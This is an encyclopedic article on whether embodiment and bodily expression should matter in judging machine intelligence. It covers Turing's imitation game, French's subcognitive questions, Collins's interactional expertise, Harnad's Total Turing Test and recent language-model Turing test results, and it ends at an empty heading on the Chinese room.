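# Embodiment and physical expression in judging whether a system is intelligent

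## Why Turing hid the body, and three ways it can matter

Embodiment, in research on artificial intelligence, means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. A warehouse robot has such a body, unlike a chatbot. A character that perceives and moves inside a simulated world has virtual embodiment. Bodies matter when testing intelligence because people usually encounter a machine's abilities through some physical representation of it, which may be a robot, an animated face, a voice or plain text. If the machine has a body, people also see its bodily expression, meaning its gaze, facial expression, gesture, posture, movement and timing. Researchers disagree about how much of this should count. Some hold that a machine without senses and limbs lacks part of intelligence, while others think a body mainly influences the judges.

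The usual starting point is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the text-only form that became standard, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. The judge cannot see, hear or touch either of them. Turing chose this arrangement deliberately, although in 1948 he had described a thinking machine with cameras and wheels.

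### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a party game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and then decides which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. The answers are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter (a typewriter linked by wire to another), so that tone of voice doesn't help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before, and he proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Most later writers use the simpler version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia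 of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, in which the interrogator has to tell a person from a machine and sex plays no part.

In the game with the man and the woman, typing only stops C from winning at once. When a machine plays, typing has the larger purpose of separating physical from intellectual abilities, between which Turing wrote that the new question draws a "fairly sharp line". No engineer could yet make a material indistinguishable from human skin, and Turing saw little point in "dressing up" a thinking machine "in such artificial flesh" even if one could. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. C may ask about almost anything, and Turing's examples include a sonnet, an addition and a chess problem. The players may boast of their strength or heroism, but C cannot demand a demonstration.

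Turing took the same position in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, saying that nobody interested in thinking cares that the brain has "the consistency of cold porridge" (IEEE Spectrum, *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*).

Typing hides a player's appearance, including skin, face and voice. It also rules out physical action, since a player at a teleprinter cannot pick anything up or find its way across a room. Turing argued only for the first exclusion. His remarks about flesh and beauty competitions are good reasons for ignoring appearance, but they do not explain why a test of intelligence should ignore what a player can do with its hands and eyes. The cognitive scientist Harnad makes this complaint in a commentary on the 1950 paper, where he says the test should exclude appearance but not performance. His own Total Turing Test requires human-like performance in both language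 and physical action.

Timing is one piece of bodily expression that still gets through the teleprinter. In Turing's sample dialogue, the player asked to add 34957 and 70764 pauses for about thirty seconds and then answers 105621, which is too low by a hundred. Turing says later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. An instant answer would also give it away, so a machine without a body still has to imitate how long a person takes.

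### The machine with cameras and wheels

Turing had considered the opposite approach in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report that remained unpublished until 1970. The roboticist Brooks describes the proposal in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* (2011). Turing imagined taking a whole man and replacing every part of him with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms" (motorised arms). The electronic brain would be too large to carry, so it would stay put and control the body from a distance. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he rejected it as slow and impractical. He added that even such a creature would have no contact with food, sex or sport.

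Turing preferred to see what a brain could do more or less without a body, and listed five fields for it: games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Learning languages would be the most human of these achievements, but it seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and moving about to be feasible for such a machine. This doubt is awkward because the test he soon proposed relies entirely on conversation.

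By 1950 Turing had loosened this position. He discussed a "child machine" that would learn by instruction, and conceded that it might have no eyes, and no legs to go out and fill the coal scuttle. He did not think this mattered much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Keller could still touch and move, though, so her case shows only that a learner can do without some senses, not without all of them. At the end of the paper Turing described two routes to machine intelligence. One was to start with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He said he did not know which was right and that people should try both.

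So Turing's test and his advice on building machines treat the body differently, but they don't contradict each other, because a body might be the best way to acquire an ability that a typed conversation can then measure. One remark suggests that he did not think physical and intellectual abilities could be completely separated. He expected a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to be enough for the game, "at any rate against a blind man", because he supposed that most of the brain's storage holds visual impressions. The qualification makes sense only if a sighted competitor could draw on those impressions in typed answers. This is close to the cognitive scientist Robert French's later claim that text already probes the body.

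### Ability, evidence and influence

Critics of the text-only test often say that a sound test must explicitly examine the body. This demand can mean at least three things, depending on the role the body plays in judging intelligence.

The body can be part of the ability under test. If intelligence includes finding the coal scuttle, working out how to carry it and coping when the door sticks, then a machine that only describes these things has not shown the ability. The tester therefore scores the body's performance by setting physical tasks and counting successes. Whether the machine looks like a person is irrelevant here, as Harnad and Turing would agree.

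A body can also provide evidence of an ability that is not itself bodily. Suppose someone asks a robot which of two cups is full, and the robot turns its camera from one cup to the other before replying. The movement isn't scored, but it suggests that the robot looked to find the answer, whereas the same words on a screen could have come from a guess. This evidence is only as good as the link between the movement and the process behind the answer, since an engineer can program a robot to turn its camera toward cups it cannot see.

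A body can also influence the judge. If two machines give identical replies, one through a speaker in a box and the other through a robot with large eyes, people may rate the robot as cleverer. Examining the body here means controlling for it, by varying the body while keeping the answers the same, varying the answers while keeping the body the same, or hiding the body. Turing's teleprinter hides the body, which is a severe control, so in this sense the text-only test already treats the body explicitly. But the teleprinter also prevents anyone from scoring physical ability or observing physical evidence.

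These demands conflict in practice, because a judge who must watch a robot work to score it also sees its face. A tester can reduce the conflict by using instruments, or people who see only the results of the task, to do the scoring. But a test in which one human judge watches the machine and forms an overall impression mixes all three roles.

People also disagree about what Turing's game was supposed to establish, and Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, distinguishes three readings. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is just behaving as a thinker behaves, so anyone who accepts it and counts physical action as behaviour will want the test to include physical abilities. On the inductive reading, success in the game is evidence about processes inside the machine, and bodily behaviour is useful to the extent that it adds to that evidence. On the response-dependence reading, which Proudfoot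 defends, a machine thinks if people react to it as a thinker under suitable conditions.

*Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) gives the main argument for this last view, which is that the game measures the interrogator. Turing counted how often the interrogator goes wrong. That would be an indirect and unreliable way to measure a machine's behaviour, since the interrogator may simply be gullible. In 1948 Turing had also called intelligence an "emotional concept" that depends partly on "our own state of mind and training". Proudfoot compares intelligence with colour. On one theory, a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Similarly, she holds that a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.

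If Proudfoot is right, the body's influence on the judge is harder to dismiss as error, because the concept of intelligence is about how people respond, and a robot's face changes their response. Whether that influence is legitimate then depends on whether a visible face belongs among the normal conditions for judging. Turing's conditions were typed ones, so on this reading the teleprinter helps to fix what he meant by intelligence, and a critic who wants the robot in full view is proposing a different standard. Experiments that compare how clever a machine seems with how well it performs usually assume the more ordinary view that the two can differ. That assumption seems reasonable for specific abilities such as arithmetic or finding objects, but it is more open to question for intelligence as a whole.

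### Where the text-only test stands

Machines now pass the text-only test in its standard form, as Jones and Bergen (2026) report in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to message one human and one machine at the same time. Both tried to appear human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which one was human and gave a confidence rating and a reason. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in just over four minutes.

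The machines were three large language models (GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta) and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Some of the models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers delayed all the machines' messages, with longer delays for longer messages, which controlled for timing, the one bodily cue that remains in a typed conversation.

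A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it over the real person. GPT-4.5 with the persona reached 73% and ELIZA 23%. Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 396 fifteen-minute games to see whether more time would help the interrogators. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59%.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
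|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Earlier three-party tests had the opposite result. Jones and Bergen cite two, including one reported in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), in which interrogators detected older language models more than 90% of the time. The three-party design is demanding because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

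Jones and Bergen doubt that the result is much evidence of intelligence in the usual sense. They suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human and differs from their idea of a machine. Their transcripts support this. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned style of language and the flow of the conversation. They correctly treated not knowing something as a sign of being human. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

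The persona is perhaps the best evidence for their reading. It roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without any change to the underlying model, so the gain came from manner. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks cannot fully explain a win, because the machine has to seem more human than the actual person beside it. That is partly fair, but they also grant that the human players might have done equally well if told to act like an introverted nineteen-year-old. Hiding the body removed one influence on the judge but left others, including slang and typing errors.

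### Why 50% accuracy is not enough

What counts as passing has never been settled. One possible standard is that judges are right half the time, as they would be by tossing a coin. Some accounts instead use Turing's forecast that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a prediction about progress, separate from the test. That separation is sensible, because in Jones and Bergen's data the Prolific interrogators were right against ELIZA only 73% of the time, so ELIZA nearly met the forecast. Turing himself compared the machine's results with the interrogator's error rate in the game between the man and the woman, which need not be 50%.

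Even where 50% is the agreed line, accuracy combines two things that should be kept apart. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells humans from machines. Response bias is how far the judge leans towards one answer whatever the case. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates them. Suppose judges meet one player at a time and answer "human" or "machine". Let H be the share of human cases they call human, and F the share of machine cases they call human. Then

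d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where d′ measures sensitivity and c measures bias. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The model behind the formulas assumes that each player gives the judge an impression of humanness that varies from case to case along a bell curve, with one curve for humans and another of equal width for machines. The distance between the two curves is d′. The judge says "human" whenever the impression exceeds some threshold, and c is the distance of that threshold from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means a lean towards "machine" and a negative c a lean towards "human".

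Unbiased judges with a d′ of 1 who see equal numbers of humans and machines call 69% of the humans and 31% of the machines human, so their accuracy is 69%. If they become so afraid of being fooled that they nearly always say "machine", they might call only 6.7% of the humans and 0.6% of the machines human. Their d′ is still about 1, but their accuracy drops to 53%, even though the machine is no better at imitation. Turing saw this risk in the 1952 broadcast, where he described a version of the game in which each juror questions a single hidden player. As Proudfoot notes, he warned that jurors might say "machine" every time to avoid embarrassment.

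An uneven mix of humans and machines can have the same effect. Judges who call 90% of humans and 60% of machines human have a d′ slightly above 1, but if only one player in five is human, they are right exactly half the time.

Jones and Bergen's design deals with much of this. The interrogator must choose which of two players is the human, which makes the other the machine. F therefore equals 1 − H, the two z values cancel, and c is zero whatever the interrogator thinks of machines in general. Interrogators could also have scored 50% by not paying attention and guessing. But the same interrogators picked the real person over ELIZA about three times in four, so they were paying enough attention to notice a weak imitation.

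Failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates. If we treat the games as independent, that result fits any true win rate from roughly 36% to 55%, and at the lower end the students would be identifying the human almost two times in three. GPT-4.5's results do not have this weakness, because interrogators did pick up a difference between the model and the people. But they misread it and usually took the model for the human, so d′ is negative, with H at 27% and F at 73%. Strictly speaking, as Jones and Bergen acknowledge, the model was distinguishable from a human and still won.

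The measures d′ and c also apply when the judge can see a body. A friendly face might make judges more willing to say "human" of anything with that face, which would raise both H and F and shift c without changing d′. Stiff or badly timed movement might instead make the machine easier to tell from a human, which would raise d′.

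## What typed answers reveal about a body

Turing's teleprinter hides a player's body from the judge, but typed answers can still depend on having one. French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that a judge who asks the right questions can detect differences in senses and limbs through text alone. If he is right, the text-only test is already an implicit test of the body, because a bodily difference can decide the result even though nobody scores it.

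### Questions about associations

French called a question subcognitive if it reveals low-level, unconscious mental structure. He meant the network of associations that people build up over a lifetime, in which one idea brings others to mind more or less strongly. For someone who has baked cakes, the thought of breaking the eggs brings to mind mixing in the flour, because the steps happen in that order. French thought programmers could not work out the strengths of these associations in advance for all human ideas. He believed a machine could acquire them practically only by experiencing the world as people do.

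His first proposal uses the time people take to recognise words. In a lexical decision task, a person sees a string of letters and decides whether it is a word. People recognise "butter" faster just after seeing "bread" than just after seeing "dog". The judge gives this task to a sample of people the day before the test, then gives it to both players and compares their recognition times with the sample's. The method needs a link that transmits reaction times accurately, so it would not have worked in Jones and Bergen's games, where the researchers delayed the machines' messages.

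Because critics might object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, French also offered questions that look like ordinary conversation but draw on the same associations. One asks how plausible "Flugly" is, from 0 to 10, as a child's name for a teddy bear, and then as the surname of a glamorous film star. The word is in no dictionary, but French suggested that it calls up "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling, which makes it a better name for the bear. Other questions ask how well one thing would serve as another, such as purses as weapons or jackets as blankets. When asked to rate dry leaves as hiding places, most people think of children hiding in piles of them, although no definition of dry leaves includes this. A judge could also ask for ratings of jokes, lines of poetry or advertising slogans.

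French thought no rule could exclude such questions, because any broad conversation contains some. Even in Turing's sample dialogue, the speakers discuss the wording of a Shakespeare sonnet.

The body matters because it shapes the experience that the associations come from. French imagined a being exactly like a person except that its eyes are on its knees. Long trousers, bicycles and crowded hallways would mean something different to it. Nobody would call eye position essential to intelligence, but French expected that enough typed questions would reveal it.

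### Comparing the players with a human sample

To use these questions, the judge needs to know how people answer them. In the procedure French (2000) described in *Peeking behind the screen*, the judge writes a long list of questions and puts them to a large random sample from the population that will supply the human player. The distribution of their answers is the "human subcognitive profile". Both players then answer the same list, and the judge identifies as human the player whose answers are statistically closer to the profile.

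French did not give a formula for closeness, but a simple one will do. For question i, let m be the sample's mean rating, s its standard deviation and a the player's answer. With n questions, the player's distance from the profile is

D = (1/n) × Σ ((aᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ)²

Dividing by s makes a gap count for less on questions where people disagree. The table shows the calculation for four of French's questions, rated from 0 to 10. He guessed that people would give dry leaves about 4 and radios 3 or 4. The other figures are invented.

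| Question | Mean | SD | Player A | Player B | A's squared gap | B's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry leaves as hiding places | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Radios as musical instruments | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Purses as weapons | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Grand pianos as wheelbarrows | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Player A's gaps add up to 2.5, so D is 0.63. Player B's add up to 10.5, so D is 2.63, and the judge names A as the human. Only the pattern over the whole list counts, since B gave a perfectly normal answer about purses and A was a full standard deviation away on two questions.

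Four questions are too few to rely on, because a real person can have unusual opinions about pianos. In 1990 French suggested using 50 to 100. Suppose a machine's ratings vary as much as a person's but are centred half a standard deviation away from the human mean on every question. If the answers are independent and follow bell curves, the judge will pick the right player about 79% of the time with 50 questions, 87% with 100 and 99% with 400. This is why French could say that a long enough list always exposes a machine whose associations differ from ours. Real ratings are not fully independent, so the judge would need more questions to reach the same accuracy.

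However, a machine could exploit the rule of picking the closer player by giving the mean answer to every question. It would have a D of 0, while a typical person has a D of about 1 because individuals differ from the human average, so the machine would beat nearly every human. A careful judge would have to suspect a player whose answers are too close to the mean, and the machine would then have to imitate human variation as well as human opinion.

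### Questions about hands, mouths and eyes

The later paper includes more direct questions about the body. In one, French tells the players to press their palms together as if praying and fold down the two middle fingers until the knuckles touch, keeping the other fingertips together. They then try to separate the other pairs of fingers one at a time, and people find that they can't separate their ring fingers. This is a quirk of human muscles that an engineer would have no reason to build into a robot hand. A person can find this out by trying it, but a machine without such hands needs a detailed theory of how they move.

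Another question asks what a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels most like: cold water poured on the head, a slap on the backside, a foot waking up after being asleep, or a mouthful of cold soup. French says everyone he asked chose the foot without hesitation, although none of them had considered the question before. He doesn't say how many people he asked.

He also proposed using the screen to find the blind spot, the place in each eye where the optic nerve leaves and light isn't detected. The player touches its nose to an X on the screen to fix the position of its eyes, and letters flash briefly at various places. A person will miss the letters that fall on the blind spot. This example is less convincing as a defence of the text-only test, because it relies on where and when letters appear as well as on what they spell. The judge also has to trust that the hidden player is touching its nose to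 the screen.

All of these questions work best when they are new. French's article explains what the ring fingers do, so any machine trained on it can give the right answer without having hands. French replies that judges can keep inventing new ones. His argument therefore depends on whether a machine can answer new questions of this kind from what it has read about old ones.

### The rock and the seagull

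French concluded that there is no need for a harder test in which the judge can see and touch the players, such as Harnad's Total Turing Test. French compared this proposal to a committee of sports professors who certify people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock with their bare hands. Critics object that someone might do it by a trick, so the committee raises the weight to 25 tonnes. The change makes no difference, because nobody could lift the first rock. Similarly, French thought that only something with a body and a life very like ours could pass a rigorous text-only test, so removing the screen would add nothing.

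French's questions answer someone who wants a bodily test in order to catch more machines, but they don't answer Harnad's complaint that the typed test leaves out physical performance. They treat the body as evidence of a human life and don't measure what a body can do. For example, a person who became paralysed as an adult could answer every question about fingers and bicycles without being able to pick up a cup.

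French also concluded that the text-only test detects only human-like intelligence, and he explained this with a story about flight. On a large Nordic island, the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying. They can't define it as moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, or as staying aloft, because clouds and balloons do, or as having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. They give up and adopt a Seagull Test. They watch a real seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another, and they certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell the two apart.

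The Seagull Test correctly rejects pebbles and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jet aircraft, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps seagulls from other islands. The philosophers accept this because they claimed only that anything that passes can fly, so failing proves nothing. French argued that such a test reveals very little about flight in general, and that the Turing test likewise reveals very little about intelligence in general. It would reject a brilliant machine that had not lived as a human, as well as the person with eyes on his knees. French acknowledged that people from other cultures and people with disabilities would fail too. The Turing test is also pass or fail, although intelligence seems to come in degrees, from spiders through sparrows and dogs to adult humans. He thought researchers would learn more by studying abilities such as forming categories, learning concepts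 and making analogies.

Both conclusions depend on the premise that a machine cannot give human answers without a human body and a human life. If that premise is false, a machine could pass the typed test without ever having handled anything, and the case for testing physical ability separately would be stronger. The seagull story does not depend on this premise, because a helicopter would still fail the test even if some other machine could imitate a seagull perfectly.

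### Answers from text alone

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) used a search engine to answer some of French's questions. He agreed that the Turing test is too closely tied to human beings. But unlike French, he thought a computer without a body could answer like a person, because people have written down so much of what they experience.

His method measures how often words occur near each other. To rate radios as musical instruments, he searched the AltaVista index of about 350 million web pages for pages with "radios" within ten words of "musical instruments". He divided that number by the number of pages containing "radios". For "Flugly" he searched for words beginning with "Flu", reasoning that people judge an invented name by similar names they know. Within each group of questions he gave the lowest ratio a 1 and the highest a 10, and spaced the others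 in between. He fixed the rules beforehand and allowed himself one attempt per question, so that he could not adjust the searches until the answers looked right.

| Question | Pages with both terms | Pages searched | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flugly as a glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
| Flugly as a film accountant | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| Flugly as a teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |
| Banana peels as musical instruments | 1 | 2,998 | 1 |
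| Radios as musical instruments | 1,253 | 1,006,207 | 4 |
| Coconut shells as musical instruments | 5 | 1,880 | 10 |

The order matches French's intuitions about Flugly, although he thought the name was good for the accountant. Turney also asked about smells, comparing how often "nice" and "bad" appeared near each phrase. Cut grass and fresh bread scored 10, and the ocean scored 7. A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor both scored 5, the default when the search found nothing either way.

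Some of these answers rest on very little evidence. The single page linking an actress to "Flu" was about a milk advertising campaign and contained the word "Fluid". Turney checked the answers only with an informal survey, not against a human profile as French's judge would. He also designed the searches himself and admitted that his own unconscious associations might have guided him. Still, he showed that ordinary text contains usable traces of bodily experience. A crude count recovered some of them in 2001, which makes it hard to maintain that a machine must have smelled bread to rate its smell.

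Large language models learn from far more text and can answer such questions directly. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings with people's for about 4,442 words. (Grounding connects a symbol to what it stands for through something other than more symbols.) The human ratings came from two existing collections, the Glasgow norms with 829 participants and the Lancaster norms with 3,500. They cover qualities such as how pleasant a word is, how strongly people experience what it refers to through each sense, and how much they use body parts such as the hands or mouth to act on it.

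The models resembled people most on ratings that had little to do with the body, less on the senses, and least on movement. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on the visual ratings. This roughly fits what French would have predicted, that text conveys opinions better than sensations and actions. But the researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early Google models, which much stronger systems have since replaced, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of what a current model could do. The benefit from images also shows that a machine can narrow the gap without a human body, or any body that acts.

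In Jones and Bergen's games, asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies for finding the machine. A model can describe a childhood fall from a bicycle in convincing detail because many people have written about theirs. French could fairly reply that these interrogators were improvising in a short chat, with no polled sample and nothing like a hundred ratings to compare. Their failure shows that it is hard to tell whether a respondent has a body through ordinary conversation, which is how people usually run the test. The games cannot settle whether a carefully prepared judge could still tell with the newest models.

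### Learning from talk

The sociologist Harry Collins also doubts that each speaker needs the relevant bodily experience, but his argument emphasises conversation within a community. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, describe "interactional expertise", the ability to talk about a practice as its practitioners do without being able to perform it. Collins noticed it in himself in the late 1990s, after years among gravitational-wave physicists. He could argue with them about noise in their detectors, although he was not a physicist.

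In this theory, a language depends on the bodies of most of its speakers, but an individual can learn it without having a similar body. A language has words for chairs because most of its speakers spend time sitting and have knees that bend in the right direction. Someone who has never sat down can still learn those words from the others. Collins and Evans imagine a lion cub that can speak and grows up among people. It would learn to recognise chairs and talk about them as we do, "in spite of its funny legs". Their real example is Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth but completely fluent. They concede that Sacks had other purposes and that his account is not a reliable basis for the theory.

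The strong interactional hypothesis holds that someone who has learned only how practitioners talk can in principle become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. This contradicts French, who expected bodily differences to show in the answers.

Collins and his colleagues tested the idea with imitation games between people. A judge types questions to two hidden players, one who belongs to a group and one who pretends to. In the best-known experiment, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and judges could not tell them from people who did, according to an interview with Collins quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). Collins attributed this to colour-blind people spending their whole lives among people who talk about colour. In the companion experiment, people without perfect pitch, the ability to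 name a musical note on hearing it, pretended to have it. People without perfect pitch rarely live among people who have it, and judges who had it could pick out the pretenders.

Comparing the groups in this way helps separate the effect of a person's body from the effect of the talk they have heard. Both groups of pretenders lacked the relevant perception, but only one had heard people talk about it all their lives. Later games made the comparison with just two groups, blind and sighted people. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes how sighted people pretended to be blind before blind judges, and blind people pretended to be sighted before sighted judges. Judges typically asked six to eight questions. The blind pretenders did better, which fits the theory, since blind people hear sighted people talk all the time and few sighted people spend much time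 with blind people. Collins and Evans had expected the blind participants to reveal the limits of the hypothesis and were surprised when they did not.

These games were fairly loose measurements. Arsal and colleagues point out that some judges may have asked harder questions than others, and that the analysis treated results as independent even though people played several roles. In their version, eight blind and eight sighted people described their thoughts while crossing a street, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. Separate judges, including sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, read the transcripts one at a time, which let the researchers calculate sensitivity and response bias. The results again supported the idea that people can pick up another group's unspoken knowledge by spending time with it. However, some blind participants could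 perceive light or hand movements, so the study did not test a complete absence of sight.

The test in which Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist also had restrictions. Collins and Evans report that the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Questions about personal history, such as who supervised a player's doctorate, did not come up. French's judge would hardly have agreed to these limits, because subcognitive questions depend on incidental details.

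### How much body a speaker needs

Philosophers objected that these experiments remove too little of the body. Colour-blind people can see, and blind people can walk, touch and feel pain. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, argued that Collins misunderstood what embodiment is and that his sociological approach made the mistake worse. Collins (2004), in *The trouble with Madeleine*, says they accused him, in part, of not treating the body holistically enough. Their side of the debate considers Madeleine a poor example of a mind without a body because she had, for instance, a sense of front and back, which a computer in a box lacks.

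The argument continued in *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), a four-part exchange. Evan Selinger granted that the experiments were valuable but said that Collins underestimated the body's part in acquiring a first language. He challenged Collins to explain how something without a body could become fluent in any language. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had long argued that computers need bodies to be intelligent, thought both men had a point but objected that talk cannot replace the bodily engagement that full understanding requires.

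Collins conceded that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought, but replied that the body Selinger's argument required was still only a "vestigial thing". He preferred to ask whether and how the ability to join in a community's talk declines as the body becomes more minimal. Researchers can investigate that by experiment, whereas dividing the world into things with and without bodies settles little. Dreyfus's objection is harder to test. If full understanding means something that never shows in conversation, no imitation game could reveal its absence, and the dispute is partly about what "understanding" means.

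Apart from her senses, Madeleine also differs from a machine because she was born with a human brain, which evolved in creatures with human bodies. A computer does not inherit such a brain, so her fluency does not show that a computer could become fluent in the same way. Collins and Evans themselves now think the strong hypothesis should be modified, because some conditions present from birth affect early brain development.

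Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test until someone found a way to embed it in social life, though it would probably need only a minimal body. Language models have since won Jones and Bergen's games after learning largely from written text. Collins could reply that those games were not demanding enough, or that absorbing so much human writing is itself a kind of immersion. The second reply would stretch his idea considerably, since he meant taking part in a community's conversations. The results fit his claim about the body better, because the winning models had no body.

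## Tests that require a body

Models without bodies can pass typed conversation tests, so anyone who wants to know what a machine can do physically has to test that directly. The best-known proposal is Harnad's Total Turing Test, which dates from a time when no machine could hold a convincing typed conversation. French thought Harnad's test was unnecessary because he expected the typed test to be hard enough.

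### Harnad's argument for a robot

*Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) starts from the other-minds problem. Nobody can be sure that another person has a mind without being that person. In practice, we assume that someone has a mind if they act just as a person with a mind would. Harnad regards this habit as an informal Turing test and sees no reason to hold a machine to a different standard.

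Besides exchanging messages, people recognise objects, handle them and describe what is in front of them, and we take all of this into account when we judge their intelligence. A test that counts only typing is therefore arbitrary. Harnad concluded that the candidate should be a robot that can do everything real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that nobody can distinguish from a person's.

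Harnad also had a scientific reason. He sees these tests as checks on theories of how the mind works, and a theory that covers only a fragment of behaviour can easily be wrong. He compares it to a law of motion that applies only to some objects in some situations. Anyone could invent any number of such laws, and most would fail when extended to everything else. There are many ways to build a machine that plays chess, but far fewer ways to build one that plays chess, holds a conversation and finds its own way to the table.

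Harnad agrees with Turing that appearance should not count, since other species look nothing like us and surely have minds. In 1991 he thought a robot's exterior was less likely to prejudice judges than in Turing's day, because films had made audiences fond of metal heroes. He offered no measurements to support this guess.

Harnad applies his distinction between appearance and performance to faces. He considers the shape of a face irrelevant but counts facial expression, because people produce expressions in response to events. He thinks blushing and pupil dilation arguably count too. The distinction is harder to apply here because a robot cannot blush without something like skin.

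### The ladder from t1 to T5

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, made the Total Turing Test one level in a series.

| Level | What the machine must match |
|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess |
| T2 | Everything a person can do in words |
| T3 | Everything a person can do in words and physical action |
| T4 | The same, plus the internal workings of the body and brain |
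| T5 | Everything that anyone could physically measure, down to the molecules |

The t1 level of Harnad's hierarchy has a small t, for "toy", because it covers models of fragments of human ability, while a Turing test demands the full range. In 2001 Harnad placed all existing research at this level. T3 is the Total Turing Test. A T4 machine could exchange organs or brain tissue with a person, although its parts might be synthetic, and a T5 machine is made of the same biological molecules as we are.

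Harnad's T2, which he calls the pen-pal test, is much harder than the typed tests people run. The machine must be able to correspond with many different people for a lifetime. Harnad thinks fooling 70% of judges on one occasion has no scientific meaning. By this standard, Jones and Bergen's games of up to fifteen minutes are far too short to settle whether a machine has passed.

Even a test conducted by letter might require senses. Harnad imagines enclosing a photograph or a blue object with a letter and asking for comments. He expects that a computer with no sensors would be unable to comment on either. Many language models can now respond to the photograph, but they rely on someone else's camera to do the sensing, and they would still have trouble with the blue object.

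To show why he stops at T3, Harnad asks you to imagine nine friends you have known for forty years. All nine behave exactly like people and cry when someone hurts them. Then you learn that all of them are artificial. Three have non-human insides, three have synthetic parts that work just as ours do, and three are biologically identical to us. Harnad asks which of them you could safely deprive of civil rights. He expects the answer to be none, which would mean that differences above T3 do not affect our judgement.

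The example is more persuasive about how to treat the friends than about whether they have minds. Wrongly taking away someone's rights is much worse than wrongly granting them, so a cautious person might protect all nine while doubting that all nine have minds. Harnad's argument about brain evidence is better. Suppose a doctor takes a certain brain signal as a sign that an unresponsive patient is conscious. The doctor can trust the signal only because earlier patients who had it woke up and reported what they had heard. Internal evidence is useful once someone has matched it with behaviour, so behaviour remains the final check. Harnad accepts that neuroscience may help engineers reach T3, and that some kinds of internal machinery may turn out to be incapable of it.

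### The Chinese room

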